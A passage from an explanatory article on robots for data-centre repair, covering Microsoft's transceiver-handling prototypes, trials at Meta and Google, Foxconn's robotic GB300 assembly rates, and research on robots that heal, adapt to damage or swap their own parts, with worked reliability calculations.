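P is the load at which a rod buckles, E is the stiffness of its material, L is its length and K depends on how its ends are held. I depends on the fourth power of the rod's thickness. If every dimension halves, I falls to a sixteenth and L² to a quarter, so the rod can bear only a quarter of the load. A battery's energy and the amount of repair material on board fall with the cube of length because they depend on volume.

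The table applies these rules to an imaginary robot one metre long that can push with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object. It has a one-litre lithium battery and carries one kilogram of repair material.

| Length of robot | Force | Energy in battery | Repair material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 N | 1.8 million joules | 1 kg |
| 10 cm | 1 N | 1,800 joules | 1 g |
| 1 cm | 0.01 N | 1.8 joules | 1 mg |
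| 1 mm | 0.0001 N | 0.0018 joules | 1 microgram |

If the robot moves at the same speed at every size, its power use falls with the square of its length while its battery capacity falls with the cube, so a smaller robot's battery runs down sooner. A battery that lasts 10 hours in the one-metre robot would last 36 seconds in the one-millimetre version. Real machines can do better than these figures because gears can trade speed for force and a small robot can brace itself against its surroundings. The trend still holds, which is why the smallest machines take their energy from the liquid around them or from an outside field.

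Small robots also have poorer vision. A lens a tenth as wide collects a hundredth of the light and blurs fine detail ten times as much, although a small camera can partly compensate by getting closer. Radio communication is also harder because an antenna works best when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, which is 3 cm for Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz. A 1 mm antenna would need a frequency of around 75 gigahertz, and metal casings block both frequencies. Most robots that work inside pipes and engines therefore trail a cable, which limits how far they can go and how many corners they can turn.

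Tiny robots could make up for how little each one carries by working in large numbers, but the number needed grows quickly. A scratch 1 cm long, 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm deep has a volume of 0.1 cubic millimetres. Filling it with spheres one micrometre across would take about 120 million of them. Making that many is feasible for particles that a chemist can produce by the billion, but not for machines with motors and cameras.

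In a data centre, small robots would be most useful for inspecting coolant pipes, air ducts and the spaces under floors. Swapping parts takes more strength. Pulling out a network transceiver takes up to about 30 newtons of force. The one-metre robot in the table could manage that easily, but a version scaled down to 10 cm would have only a thirtieth of the strength needed.

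## Robots that service data centres

Unplugging a transceiver is the first step in repairing most failed network links. Microsoft chose that job for its first data-centre repair robots. Meta and Google are testing robots for other work, such as swapping cables and handling hard drives. Most of these robots are still prototypes or work under supervision. The clearest success rates come from a factory where NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn use robots to assemble parts of AI servers.

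### How technicians repair a network link

Hong and colleagues (2024) list, in order, all the repairs that Microsoft's technicians try while a link keeps failing. The last column shows how far Microsoft's robots had progressed at the time.

| Step | What the technician does | Microsoft's robots in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reseat | Pulls out the transceiver, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in | Prototype |
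| Clean | Separates the fibre from the transceiver, then cleans and inspects both | Prototype |
| Replace the transceiver | Fits a new one and cleans it | Possible in principle, with a spare on board |
| Replace the cable | Lays a new fibre in the trunks beside and above the racks | Not attempted |
| Replace the equipment at one end | Swaps the server's network card, the switch, or a line card (a board holding some of a large switch's ports) | Not attempted |

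Technicians try the easiest steps first because they don't yet know the cause. If cleaning fixes the link, the fault was probably dirt. Technicians can't do this cleaning on many shorter cables because manufacturers permanently attach the transceivers, so if reseating fails, they have to replace the whole cable.

Most of the delay in a repair comes from waiting for a technician. Suppose a link needs reseating, then cleaning, then a new transceiver, and each step needs a ticket that takes two days to reach a technician. The link will work badly for six days, although the repairs may take less than an hour. A robot already in the aisle could try the first two steps within minutes. Hong and colleagues don't say how often each step works, but if reseating fixed half of the faults and cleaning fixed half of the rest, a robot that could do only those two jobs would fix three quarters of the faults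 without a technician.

### Microsoft's gripper and cleaning unit

Microsoft's first robot is an arm with a slim gripper. It uses cameras to find the right port behind the cables, then slides the gripper between the cables, eases them apart and grips the transceiver's pull tab. The gripper presses only on the parts of the transceiver meant for handling, never on the fibre or its connector. After pulling the transceiver out, the arm can push it back in to reseat it, or carry it to the cleaning unit with the fibre still attached.

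The cleaning unit uses cameras to identify the model of transceiver and cable. A small gripper separates them, another mechanism turns the transceiver, and a third moves the inspection and cleaning tools into place. The unit cleans whatever fails inspection, using wet and dry methods, and inspects it again. It then reconnects the transceiver and cable to keep out new dirt. The unit's camera inspects the end of the fibre from a distance, which avoids the damage that technicians' usual inspection tools can cause by touching it.

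Inspecting the eight fibres in one cable takes less than 30 seconds, which Hong and colleagues say is faster than a well-trained person can do it. The whole job, from unplugging the transceiver to plugging it back in, takes a few minutes. If the unit can't get a part clean enough, it alerts a technician. The paper gives no success rate for either machine.

The variety of parts and the dense cabling caused the most difficulty. Microsoft's data centres contain tens of transceiver designs, which all fit standard sockets, but the end that a person holds varies in shape, colour, material and stiffness. Some fibre connectors have a flat face and others a face cut at eight degrees, so the inspection camera has to tilt. Hong and colleagues want manufacturers to standardise the parts that a robot has to grip. That would probably help more than a more advanced gripper, but it wouldn't change the millions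 of transceivers already in use.

The group published a second paper in May 2025, on handling transceivers among cluttered cables. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* page lists fibre installation, which the 2024 team had put aside, among the tasks its robots perform. The page gives no information on how many robots are in service or how well they work.

Other companies use robots to change network connections. A robotic patch panel is a cabinet in which a machine moves fibres from one port to another, so an operator can rewire part of a network remotely. Nokia Bell Labs demonstrated a mobile robot for similar work in 2023. These machines can route traffic around a bad fibre, but someone still has to clean or replace it.

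### Repairs that cause new faults

A technician often has to push other cables aside to reach one transceiver. The movement and vibration can make healthy links lose data, sometimes permanently. Hong and colleagues call these cascading failures.

A small risk per cable adds up. Suppose a technician moves 20 cables during each repair, and each has a 1% chance of developing a fault. Every repair then causes 0.2 new faults on average, and fixing those carries the same risk. The total number of repairs for each original fault is:

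repairs = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

A hundred faults therefore lead to 125 repairs. If the risk per cable is 3%, they lead to 250 repairs, most of them for damage that technicians caused. These risks are invented, but they show why Microsoft's engineers worked so hard on a gripper that barely disturbs its surroundings.

Robots could also warn the network before they touch its cables. A robot's software can work out which cables the arm will touch and how hard, so the network can move traffic off those links first. A technician could in theory do the same, but would have to identify every cable by hand. Hong and colleagues claim only that robots would give operators more control over cascading failures, not that they would prevent all of them.

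Operators rarely service hardware before it fails, partly because the work can cause new faults and partly because of the cost of labour. A gentle enough robot might make preventive work worthwhile. If several transceivers on a switch had needed reseating, the robot could reseat the rest during a quiet period. Whether this would help depends on the robot's error rate, because it risks damaging a healthy transceiver each time it reseats one.

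### Five levels of automation

Hong and colleagues adapted a scale that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. The examples are from Microsoft's prototypes and plans.

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Technicians | Most repairs today |
| 1: operator assistance | Technicians, using automated devices | A technician plugs a transceiver into the cleaning unit |
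| 2: partial automation | Robots do particular tasks under supervision or by remote control | The arm reseats a transceiver while someone watches |
| 3: high automation | Robots do whole jobs with limited supervision | The arm and cleaning unit handle a ticket from start to finish |
| 4: full automation | Robots do every repair without supervision | Nobody needs to enter the server halls |

In 2024 the team placed its own research between levels 2 and 3. A level 4 building wouldn't need space for people in the server halls, so designers could pack the equipment more tightly and cool it more efficiently. People could still oversee the site from elsewhere in the building.

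The team expects levels 3 and 4 to be easier once level 2 works. The history of self-driving cars suggests otherwise. Cars that steer under supervision were on sale for years before any company ran a driverless taxi service, and those services still cover limited areas. A supervised robot that fails at an unusual task may lose only a little time, but an unsupervised one has to recognise that something is wrong and leave the equipment in a safe state, even in situations its designers never thought of.

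### The case against humanoids

Companies that build humanoid robots argue that a human-shaped robot can use places and tools made for people. Hong and colleagues doubt that this applies to data centres, which they describe as designed more to allow for people than to suit them. Some racks have 52 slots and stand more than 2.3 metres tall, and even a skilled technician finds it difficult to lift a heavy server out above head height. A robot with humanlike hands would also have the same trouble with dense cabling as technicians, who sometimes pull on the cable itself because their fingers are too thick to reach the transceiver.

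Microsoft's team prefers a set of small machines that share parts, because each is cheaper than a humanoid and easier to repair, and an operator can add them gradually. They could sit inside a rack, slide along the front of a row or travel around a hall. The choice depends on how often they would be needed. At the failure rate reported for Alibaba's server links, about 0.7% a year, a rack with 100 links would need less than one link repair a year. A robot built into every rack would be idle almost all the time, even if flapping links made faults ten times as common. Sharing one robot along a row or across a hall makes more sense, but that robot has to move safely around people.

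Small specialised robots suit transceivers, which are numerous and all need the same few movements. They suit the rest of the server less well, because it has 100 or more replaceable parts and an operator won't want a separate robot for every kind of fan, drive and power supply. A wheeled base with an ordinary industrial arm and changeable grippers may be a better compromise, and Meta is testing a similar design.

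### Meta's trials

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. At Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa, two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been doing trial cabling work since June 2025. At the Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, machines from the Swiss company ABB are reseating components. Techstrong.it describes them as four-wheeled robots with six-jointed arms.

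Meta is also testing an arm made by Kinova, a Canadian company, to turn servers off and on. Software can do this on most servers through a small control chip, unless the chip has stopped responding. Some computers, such as the Mac Mini, don't have the chip. Meta presses the Mac Mini's power button with a much simpler device, which TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* compares to a finger.

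Machines that move racks and track inventory are further along and already work at several Meta sites. Their job is easier because they don't have to handle small parts. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes an earlier test of motorised carts that moved loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kg, mainly to protect staff from injury.

Workers described many everyday problems to WIRED. The Watney robots are slower than technicians and need supervision. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't distinguish green status lights from red ones. Robots stop work to recharge, and staff have to move some of them between buildings. Colour cameras would fix the status-light problem cheaply, and spare batteries would shorten the charging breaks. Dense cabling is harder to solve, and Meta has acknowledged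 internally that its robots aren't equipped for the cabling in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which are among the most expensive machines to leave idle.

The investigation's most widely repeated figure, that robots could take over up to 80% of the work, came from one Meta worker. The worker was talking about some roles and about a cable-swapping system that doesn't work well enough yet. TechRadar's headline applies the figure to "human workload" in general. The worker may know the job better than any outside analyst, but nobody has published a measurement to support the estimate.

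Supervision would also reduce the labour saved. If a robot takes three times as long as a technician and one person has to watch it throughout, the repair uses three times as much labour as before. If that person can watch six such robots at once, each repair uses half as much labour as a technician would. At levels 1 and 2, robots may therefore improve quality or safety without reducing the number of staff.

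Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. This is consistent with the trials, because most of those people would build and run new sites, while the robots would swap cables. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field has had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

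### Hard drives, tape and patrols

Google is testing robots that handle hard drives and other equipment, according to DatacenterDynamics. Google's Partha Ranganathan showed video of them at an industry conference and said robots could also move racks, monitor equipment and repair it. The company was particularly interested in robots for GPU racks because those racks are much heavier than ordinary ones.

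Drives are a sensible first component for robots to replace. Most storage servers hold rows of identical drives that slide in and out, and software can usually identify the failed one. At Backblaze's failure rate of 1.5% a year, a site with 100,000 drives would have about four failures a day, enough to give a robot regular work.

Tape libraries show how well robots can work when engineers design the storage around them. These cabinets hold thousands of tape cartridges, and a gripper on rails fetches the one a computer needs and puts it into a drive. Companies have sold them since the 1980s. Every cartridge has the same shape, a barcode and a fixed slot, and no loose cables hang in front of it. However, the robot only moves cartridges to give computers access to data, and a technician still repairs broken tape drives.

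Patrol robots are easier to buy than repair robots. Boston Dynamics charges $175,000 to $300,000 for Spot, its four-legged robot, and claims that Spot pays for itself within two years, according to *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026). Data centres use such robots mostly as guards, but the robots can also inspect equipment and find puddles or leaks. Early warning of a coolant leak could prevent expensive damage, but a person still has to stop the leak.

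### Assembling servers at Foxconn

Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* reported in October 2026 that NVIDIA and Foxconn (formally Hon Hai) had used robots for critical steps in building the GB300 NVL72, a rack that works as one large AI computer. ServerNews' Russian article *«Машины, которые делают машины»* ("Machines that make machines") gives the fullest account of the results. The robots assemble test trays, which Foxconn uses to check the systems before they go to customers.

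One task is fitting the busbar, a thick metal conductor that distributes power. The robot must pick it up, move it into place and screw it down at 16 points. The other task is plugging in four cables, two with large connectors and two with small ones. The sockets allow very little error, and the cables bend as the robot moves them.

| Task | Success rate | Target | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
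| Fit the busbar | Over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plug in the cables | 90 to 95% | Not reported | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

At 40 seconds each, the four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. The busbar time is much closer, at 29% over. The target success rate for the busbar is 99.5%, which allows one failure in 200 attempts, and the robots may fail up to ten times as often. If the 16 screws were the only possible source of failure, a 95% success rate would mean that about one screw in 300 goes wrong. Reaching 99.5% would mean reducing that to about one in 3,000.

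The reports don't make clear whether the rate for cables applies to one cable or to the set of four. If it applies to one, the robot connects all four correctly between 66% and 81% of the time. UDN's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%* adds that the robots take no more than twice as long as a skilled worker. This figure comes from a list that mixes targets with results, so it may also be a target.

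World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* describes the robots as having 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part and force sensors that detect how hard they press. NVIDIA also trained software to estimate the position and angle of small connectors from camera images, because reflections from shiny parts made the connectors hard to see. Force sensing matters because a camera can't see inside a socket once the plug covers it. If the plug catches on the rim, the force rises early, and the robot can back off before it bends a pin.

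NVIDIA chose adaptable robots because it makes relatively few test trays and often changes the design. A conventional assembly line, with a fixed machine for each movement, would be out of date before it paid for itself. Data-centre repair also involves small numbers and frequent changes, so NVIDIA's experience should apply there too. World Journal presents the robots as a success that has already raised output, but ServerNews reports that NVIDIA itself says the technology isn't ready for mass use, partly because the arms don't coordinate well when they plug in connectors.

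UDN also reports that Foxconn built the first production racks of Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300, on a "100% automated" line. This is hard to reconcile with robots that fail on one cable in ten or twenty, unless the new racks are much easier to build. They may be, because NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin's trays without internal cables and advertises much faster assembly and servicing as a result. Repair robots could benefit more from the removal of cables than from years of work on teaching them to plug cables in.

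### Why a live rack is harder

At a factory station, engineers control almost everything around the robot. The same model of tray arrives in the same position under the same lights. The parts are new, the power is off, and nothing else is within reach of the arm. If the robot fails, a worker can put the tray aside and fix it later.

In a data centre, the robot first has to drive to the rack, and any error in where it parks affects every movement of the arm. Technicians may have routed the cables differently in each rack, and the cables can hide the port. A connector may stick after three years in place. The rack may contain equipment from several makers, with missing or wrong labels, so the robot could unplug the wrong cable, which almost never happens at a factory station.

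Mistakes also do more harm in a data centre than at Foxconn because the neighbouring machines are running. A failed attempt at Foxconn wastes a few minutes and perhaps a connector. If a robot in a data centre knocks a cable loose and causes a 10-minute restart on 100,000 GPUs, the accident wastes almost 17,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two years of work for a single GPU.

A robot repairing a live rack can work more slowly than Foxconn's robots, which have to keep up with production, because the alternative is a technician who may take two days to arrive. The robot has time to photograph the cables from several angles and check each step. Designers can also simplify its job. The trays in NVIDIA's current racks connect to power as they slide in, so a robot could replace a whole tray without touching the parts inside it. Someone would then have to repair the tray elsewhere, at a bench that could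 be much like Foxconn's station.

### Success over many steps

Replacing a network card could easily take 20 steps. The robot has to find the server, shut it down, unplug each cable, slide out the tray, open it, remove the old card, fit the new one and then put everything back. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others went, and there are no second chances, the whole job succeeds with probability:

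P = pⁿ

A robot that completes each step correctly 95% of the time would finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99.5% per step, it would finish 90% of the time. Meeting NVIDIA's target for the busbar would therefore allow a robot to finish most long jobs instead of failing at most of them.

A robot that notices a failure can try again. If it detects a failed step with probability d and gets one retry, the chance that the step ends well is:

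p + (1 − p) × d × p

The table applies this to all 20 steps. It assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt.

| Retries and detection | 95% per attempt | 99.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 36% | 90% |
| One retry, robot detects half of its failures | 59% | 95% |
| One retry, robot detects 90% | 86% | 99% |
| One retry, robot detects all | 95% | 99.95% |
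| Two retries, robot detects all | 99.75% | Over 99.99% |

A robot that gets 95% of steps right, detects its failures and retries them once can outperform one that gets 99.5% right but never checks its work. Retries add few extra steps, since the first robot repeats only about one step in 20. More retries don't make up for poor detection, though. If the robot detects 90% of its failures, a second retry raises its overall success rate from 86% to 90%, and further retries add almost nothing.

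Failures that the robot misses are more troublesome than those it detects. With one retry and 90% detection, the robot gives up and alerts a technician in about 4% of jobs. In about 10%, it finishes the job without detecting the fault. Testing the whole server at the end would catch many of these faults, such as a new network card that the server can't find. But a slightly loose plug could pass that test and cause the connection to drop repeatedly a week later.

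A robot can't undo damage by retrying. If one attempt in 100 bends a pin or cracks a connector, a 20-step job can't succeed more than 82% of the time, however often the robot retries. For a repair robot, handling parts gently may matter more than getting every step right the first time.

In practice, failures also cluster. Suppose nine machines in ten are easy, with 99.5% success per step, and the tenth has such tangled cables that each step works only 54.5% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the robot now completes 81% of jobs without retries instead of 36%. One retry with perfect detection of failures raises this to only 90%, because the robot still fails on nearly all the difficult machines. An operator could accept that robot if it recognised a tangled rack before touching anything and left it for a technician.

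## Robots that repair themselves and each other

Data-centre robots wear out like the machines they service, and people currently repair them. They would need less human repair if they could heal, work around damage, swap their own parts or use tools on each other. Researchers have demonstrated some version of all four abilities, but nearly always with damage they had chosen in advance. No robot in these demonstrations repaired a failed motor, gearbox, sensor or onboard computer, although a modular robot can discard the whole module containing the failed part.

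### Soft bodies that close their own holes

A soft robot has a body of rubber or similar material and usually moves when a pump pushes air or water into its hollow chambers. It can hold delicate objects without crushing them, but a small hole lets the pressure escape, and the robot goes limp.

In 2017 Seppe Terryn and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel made a gripper, a hand and a set of artificial muscles from rubbery polymers with heat-reversible Diels–Alder bonds. They cut and pierced the parts, heated them to 80 °C for 40 minutes and let them cool. The holes closed, and the parts worked almost as well as before. The heat came from outside the robot, so someone had to notice the damage and heat the part. *Room Temperature Self-Healing in Soft Pneumatic Robotics* (2020) describes a later hand that healed without heating, even after the researchers cut it in half, as long as the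 two halves touched.

An artificial muscle from the University of Nebraska can locate a hole in itself and supply its own heat. *Intelligent Self-Healing Artificial Muscle* (Krings, McManigal and Markvicka, 2025) describes its three layers. The top layer is silicone with a row of bladders, and the middle layer is a stiffer plastic that melts when heated. Water pumped into the bladders stretches the top layer but not the middle one, so the muscle bends. The bottom layer is a skin of silicone filled with liquid-metal droplets, similar to the material Markvicka helped develop earlier at Carnegie Mellon. Four conducting lines run along the skin, with insulating material between them.

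The researchers filled the muscle with dyed water and stabbed it from below. The knife pierced the skin and the plastic, causing a leak, and burst the droplets along the cut. The droplets joined into a conducting path between neighbouring lines. A small current could then flow from one line to the next, which showed roughly where the hole was.

After the researchers released the water pressure, a current of half an amp flowed through the new path for about two minutes. The path had more resistance than the lines on either side, so it became the hottest part of the circuit, at over 210 °C. The plastic melted and sealed the hole. A larger current then broke the metal path, partly through electromigration, the process that ruins copper wires in chips. This reset the skin so it could detect another hole. When the researchers refilled the muscle, it didn't leak.

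Krings and colleagues say all this happened without manual intervention, but the muscle relied on a laboratory power supply and a source of water pressure. The silicone bladders don't melt, so a hole in the top would stay open. A hole in the bottom would also stay open if it didn't connect two of the lines, because no current could flow through it. In separate tests the skin reset itself after six cuts and six episodes of heavy pressure, but nobody knows how many times the complete muscle can heal.

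Self-healing materials would make sense for a data-centre robot's soft fingertips, because the fingertips rub against sharp metal edges all day. The pump, valves and electronics behind them would be no easier to repair.

### Learning to limp

A robot with a broken leg can often keep walking if it changes how it moves. This is fault tolerance by the definition used for chips and clusters, since the leg stays broken. Engineers used to write a separate plan for each fault they expected, so the robot couldn't handle any others. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) replaced these plans with a short trial-and-error search.

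Their robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its own speed. Each gait depended on 36 numbers, far too many to search once the robot was damaged, so the researchers did most of the searching beforehand. They sorted gaits by the fraction of time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 15,625 combinations. A computer simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and kept the fastest it found for each combination. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

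When the real robot slows down, it tries a gait that the map predicts will be fast and measures the result. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one test, leaving aside errors in measurement, the correction is:

new prediction = old prediction + s × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait)

Here s is the similarity between the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot tests a gait with a predicted speed of 0.32 metres per second and reaches only 0.05, because the gait relies on the broken leg. The prediction for a similar gait (s = 0.8) falls from 0.31 to 0.09, so the robot probably won't test it. The prediction for a very different gait (s = 0.1) falls only from 0.28 to 0.25, so that gait becomes a good candidate for the next test. The robot can search this way without identifying what broke, and it stops when it has measured a speed above 90% of the best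 remaining prediction.

The table gives median speeds in metres per second. The standard gait is a common hand-designed one, and the last column compares each learned gait with the undamaged robot's learned gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Learned gait | Share of undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
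| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

With the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the search typically took 66 seconds and eight tests. A makeshift repair restored almost all the robot's speed when combined with a new gait, but only half with the old gait. A repair robot may therefore not need to put a damaged machine back exactly as it was.

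Search methods of this kind usually need someone to return the robot to a starting position between tests. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a robot that instead learned while continuing its task. It recovered most of its ability to move among obstacles without human intervention. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) reports high success rates on a real six-legged robot with one or two legs missing, but leaves partly damaged legs for future work.

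Newer controllers adapt while the robot walks. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. Small robots can stay upright by taking quick, frequent steps, but a robot this heavy can't step fast enough. In simulation, 8,192 copies of Kyon walked over stepped pyramids, and each lost power in a random joint at a random moment. Training began with weakened joints and progressed to dead ones. The controller learned to infer which joint had failed from readings such as joint angles and body rotation. Two sets of readings, taken a fiftieth of a second apart, were almost as useful as a longer record.

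Kyon often switched to walking on three legs after a knee motor failed, but after a hip fault it could still use the damaged leg for balance. In simulation, it coped with stairs and 13-degree ramps, but the real robot had no terrain sensors and walked only on flat ground. Gravina and colleagues produced the fault in software by cutting the force requested from the motor. A motor that has really failed may jam instead of swinging freely, and the controller was not trained to handle that.

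In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) of Skild AI, a robot software company, trained a single controller for many kinds of robot. They trained it on simulated robots with randomly generated bodies, so it had to infer what kind of body it was controlling. It can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement, whereas most earlier controllers used a few hundred milliseconds. When the researchers locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, it walked on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of another, it began to step. The controller also keeps its memory after a fall, so a second attempt can go better than the first.

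Speed alone is a generous measure of recovery, since a limping robot may drift sideways or drain its battery. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), which simulates a six-legged robot, scores a gait with the formula:

q = (speu)^(1/4)

The four letters stand for speed, straightness, energy use and stability, each scored from 0 to 1 by comparison with an undamaged robot. A robot that scores 0.6 on speed, 0.5 on straightness, 0.5 on energy use and 1 on stability has a q of 0.62. If any of the four scores is zero, q is zero.

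Compensation also works better for walking than for the jobs a repair robot does with its hands. Cully and colleagues tested an arm with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, and it usually learned to compensate in under 30 seconds. But the arm had eight joints and moved in a flat plane, where two are enough to reach a point. It also only had to come within 5 cm of the centre of a bin, whereas a transceiver socket is about 2 cm wide. Most industrial arms have six joints, the minimum needed to reach any position at any angle, so they have no spare if one fails.

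### Robots that swap their own parts

A modular robot consists of repeated units that can separate and join. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a robot whose legs are complete machines that can move by themselves. The researchers removed one hind leg, then both, then everything except a single module. With a controller trained on simulated amputations, the robot used its remaining modules to move farther forward than it did with its original controller, but it did not replace the missing ones.

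In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) at Columbia University had a robot replace a module. They call this metabolism because the robot takes in some parts and discards others. By their definition, the robot may use energy and parts like its own, but no outside machinery. The modules are bars called Truss Links, which each weigh 280 grams and can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm. A magnet at each end joins a bar to other bars at almost any angle. Six bars can form a pyramid with a triangular base, and a seventh serves as a walking stick.

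The team tested what the robot could do if the walking stick lost power. A Truss Link with a nearly empty battery pulls its magnets inward and lets go. After the robot had attached itself to a spare, the researchers triggered this shutdown in the old stick, which dropped off and rolled down a slope. The robot tipped itself over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and was walking with it about six minutes after the sequence began.

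A person steered the robot by keyboard throughout, and the robot needed the slope to pick up the new part. The robot discarded the failing bar without repairing it. The bar had to detach using its own motors, so a bar with a seized motor might have stayed attached.

The process was unreliable in other experiments. When the researchers let three shapes fall off a 30 cm ledge, the bars separated and several attempts to rejoin them failed, although each shape recovered at least once. In another test, one robot lifted a flat arrangement of bars so that it could close into a pyramid. After 61 attempts with various set-ups, the final set-up worked three times in ten. The pyramids are also weak. Six bars weigh about 1.7 kg, more than the magnetic joint at the end of the walking stick can hold, so the lifting robot had to brace itself against a ledge. The materials for each bar cost over $200. Wyder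 and colleagues call practical uses "distant but inevitable", though their results are stronger evidence that such uses are distant than that they are inevitable.

In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH showed its humanoid robot, the Walker S2, changing its own battery. The robot walks to a charging rack, pulls a drained battery from its back, puts it into an empty slot and fits a charged one. It carries two batteries, so one keeps it running while it changes the other. UBTECH says the swap takes about three minutes. Engineers had to build the rack, place the batteries within reach of the robot's arms and give them connectors that need no screws. Swapping batteries restores power faster than charging from a wall socket, so the robot can work more hours a day, but it doesn't help if an arm has failed.

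The same design could make other parts replaceable. Factory robots have changed grippers automatically for decades, using couplings that lock mechanically and connect power, air and data. A robot with such a coupling at its wrist could drop off a broken hand and pick up a new one. A coupling at the shoulder could let a second robot replace the whole arm. Each coupling adds weight and another joint that can work loose, and the operator has to stock entire hands or arms even though a bearing may be the only part that broke.

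### Robots with screwdrivers

Robots designed for human technicians to service are harder to take apart. *Self-Repair and Self-Extension by Tightening Screws* (Murooka, Okada and Inaba, 2019) describes a robot at the University of Tokyo that tightened screws on its own body. Its software calculates the position of each screw from the robot's computer-aided design files. It then searches for a sequence of arm positions, with changes of grip where necessary, that brings the screwdriver to the screw. The robot can attach new parts to itself by the same method.

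Vibration loosens screws, so loose screws are a realistic fault. But the method depends on an accurate model of the robot, and damage can make that model wrong, for example when a bent bracket moves a screw from its recorded position. The robot also needs a working arm to hold the tool, and it can't take apart an arm's elbow while using that arm. A second robot avoids this problem because it can hold the tool while the broken robot is switched off.

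Robots already help each other in a limited way inside tape libraries. Some of IBM's larger libraries have two cartridge-fetching robots on the same rails. If one fails, the other can push it into a bay at the end and continue alone, so the repair can wait for a technician. This may be the most useful kind of robot-to-robot help for the near future, since the working robot can push the failed one aside without understanding the fault.

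A full repair is much harder to automate. The robot has to identify the fault, plan the order for removing parts, and cope with corrosion or missing screws. *Maintenance automation* (2025), whose manuscript dates from January 2022, states that "there is no practical solution known" for automating maintenance. Robots have become more capable since 2022, but Foxconn's trouble with cables in 2026 suggests that ordinary connectors are still difficult even at a well-arranged factory station. Robot joints also contain cables, packed into a smaller space.

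The table sets out what each experiment restored and what it depended on.

| Experiment | What broke | What came back | What people prepared | What stayed beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels gripper, hand and muscles | Soft body, by cuts and holes | Nearly full performance | Polymer body, outside heat | Pump, valves, electronics |
| Nebraska muscle | Lower layers, by a knife | Watertight muscle | Sensing skin, power and water supply | Silicone bladders, power and water supply |
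| Six-legged robot | One or two legs | 53 to 75% of speed | 13,000 simulated gaits | The legs |
| Truss Links | Power in one bar (staged) | Walking stick | Spare bar, slope, human operator | Everything inside the old bar |
| Walker S2 | Battery ran down | Power | Charging rack, matching batteries | Joints, hands, computers |
| Tokyo robot | Loose screws | A tight joint | Design files, screwdriver | Worn or broken parts |

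### How long robots last

Factory arms are very reliable. Makers commonly quote a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 50,000 hours or more, but these figures are usually calculated or based on the makers' own service records, and independent measurements are scarce. An arm's service life is shorter than its MTBF may suggest. The Danish manufacturer Universal Robots expects its arms to last 35,000 hours, or four years of continuous running.

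One limit is gear life. Many robot joints use strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup flexes with every turn. Manufacturers rate these gears by the running time after which 10% should have failed, typically 7,000 to 10,000 hours at full rated load. Expected life varies inversely with the cube of the torque, so a gear rated for 10,000 hours should last about 80,000 at half the torque. If a robot keeps working after one joint fails and another has to carry 25% more torque, the second joint's gear should last only about half as long.

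Mobile robots outside factories fail much more often than factory arms. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy collected failures of rescue and military robots in 2005 and found a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. In one study, half of the failures came from moving parts such as tracks, and in another, just over half came from the control system. The machines are old and the conditions were harsh, so a modern robot on a smooth data-centre floor should do far better. Even so, it would have to run thousands of times longer between failures than these robots did to match a factory arm.

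There is little public evidence of how reliable humanoids are. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, loading sheet-metal parts. That is less than two months of continuous running, and Figure didn't publish a mean time between failures. The forearm, which a robot would need to repair another robot, was the most common source of hardware failures, according to Figure, because motors, wiring and electronics are crowded into a small space.

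### A fleet that repairs itself

A simple model shows how long a group of robots could last if its members repaired each other. Let λ be the failures per robot for each hour of operation, τ the robot-hours of work per repair, and f the share of failures that robots can fix. The fleet then spends this share of its time on repairs:

repair share = λτ

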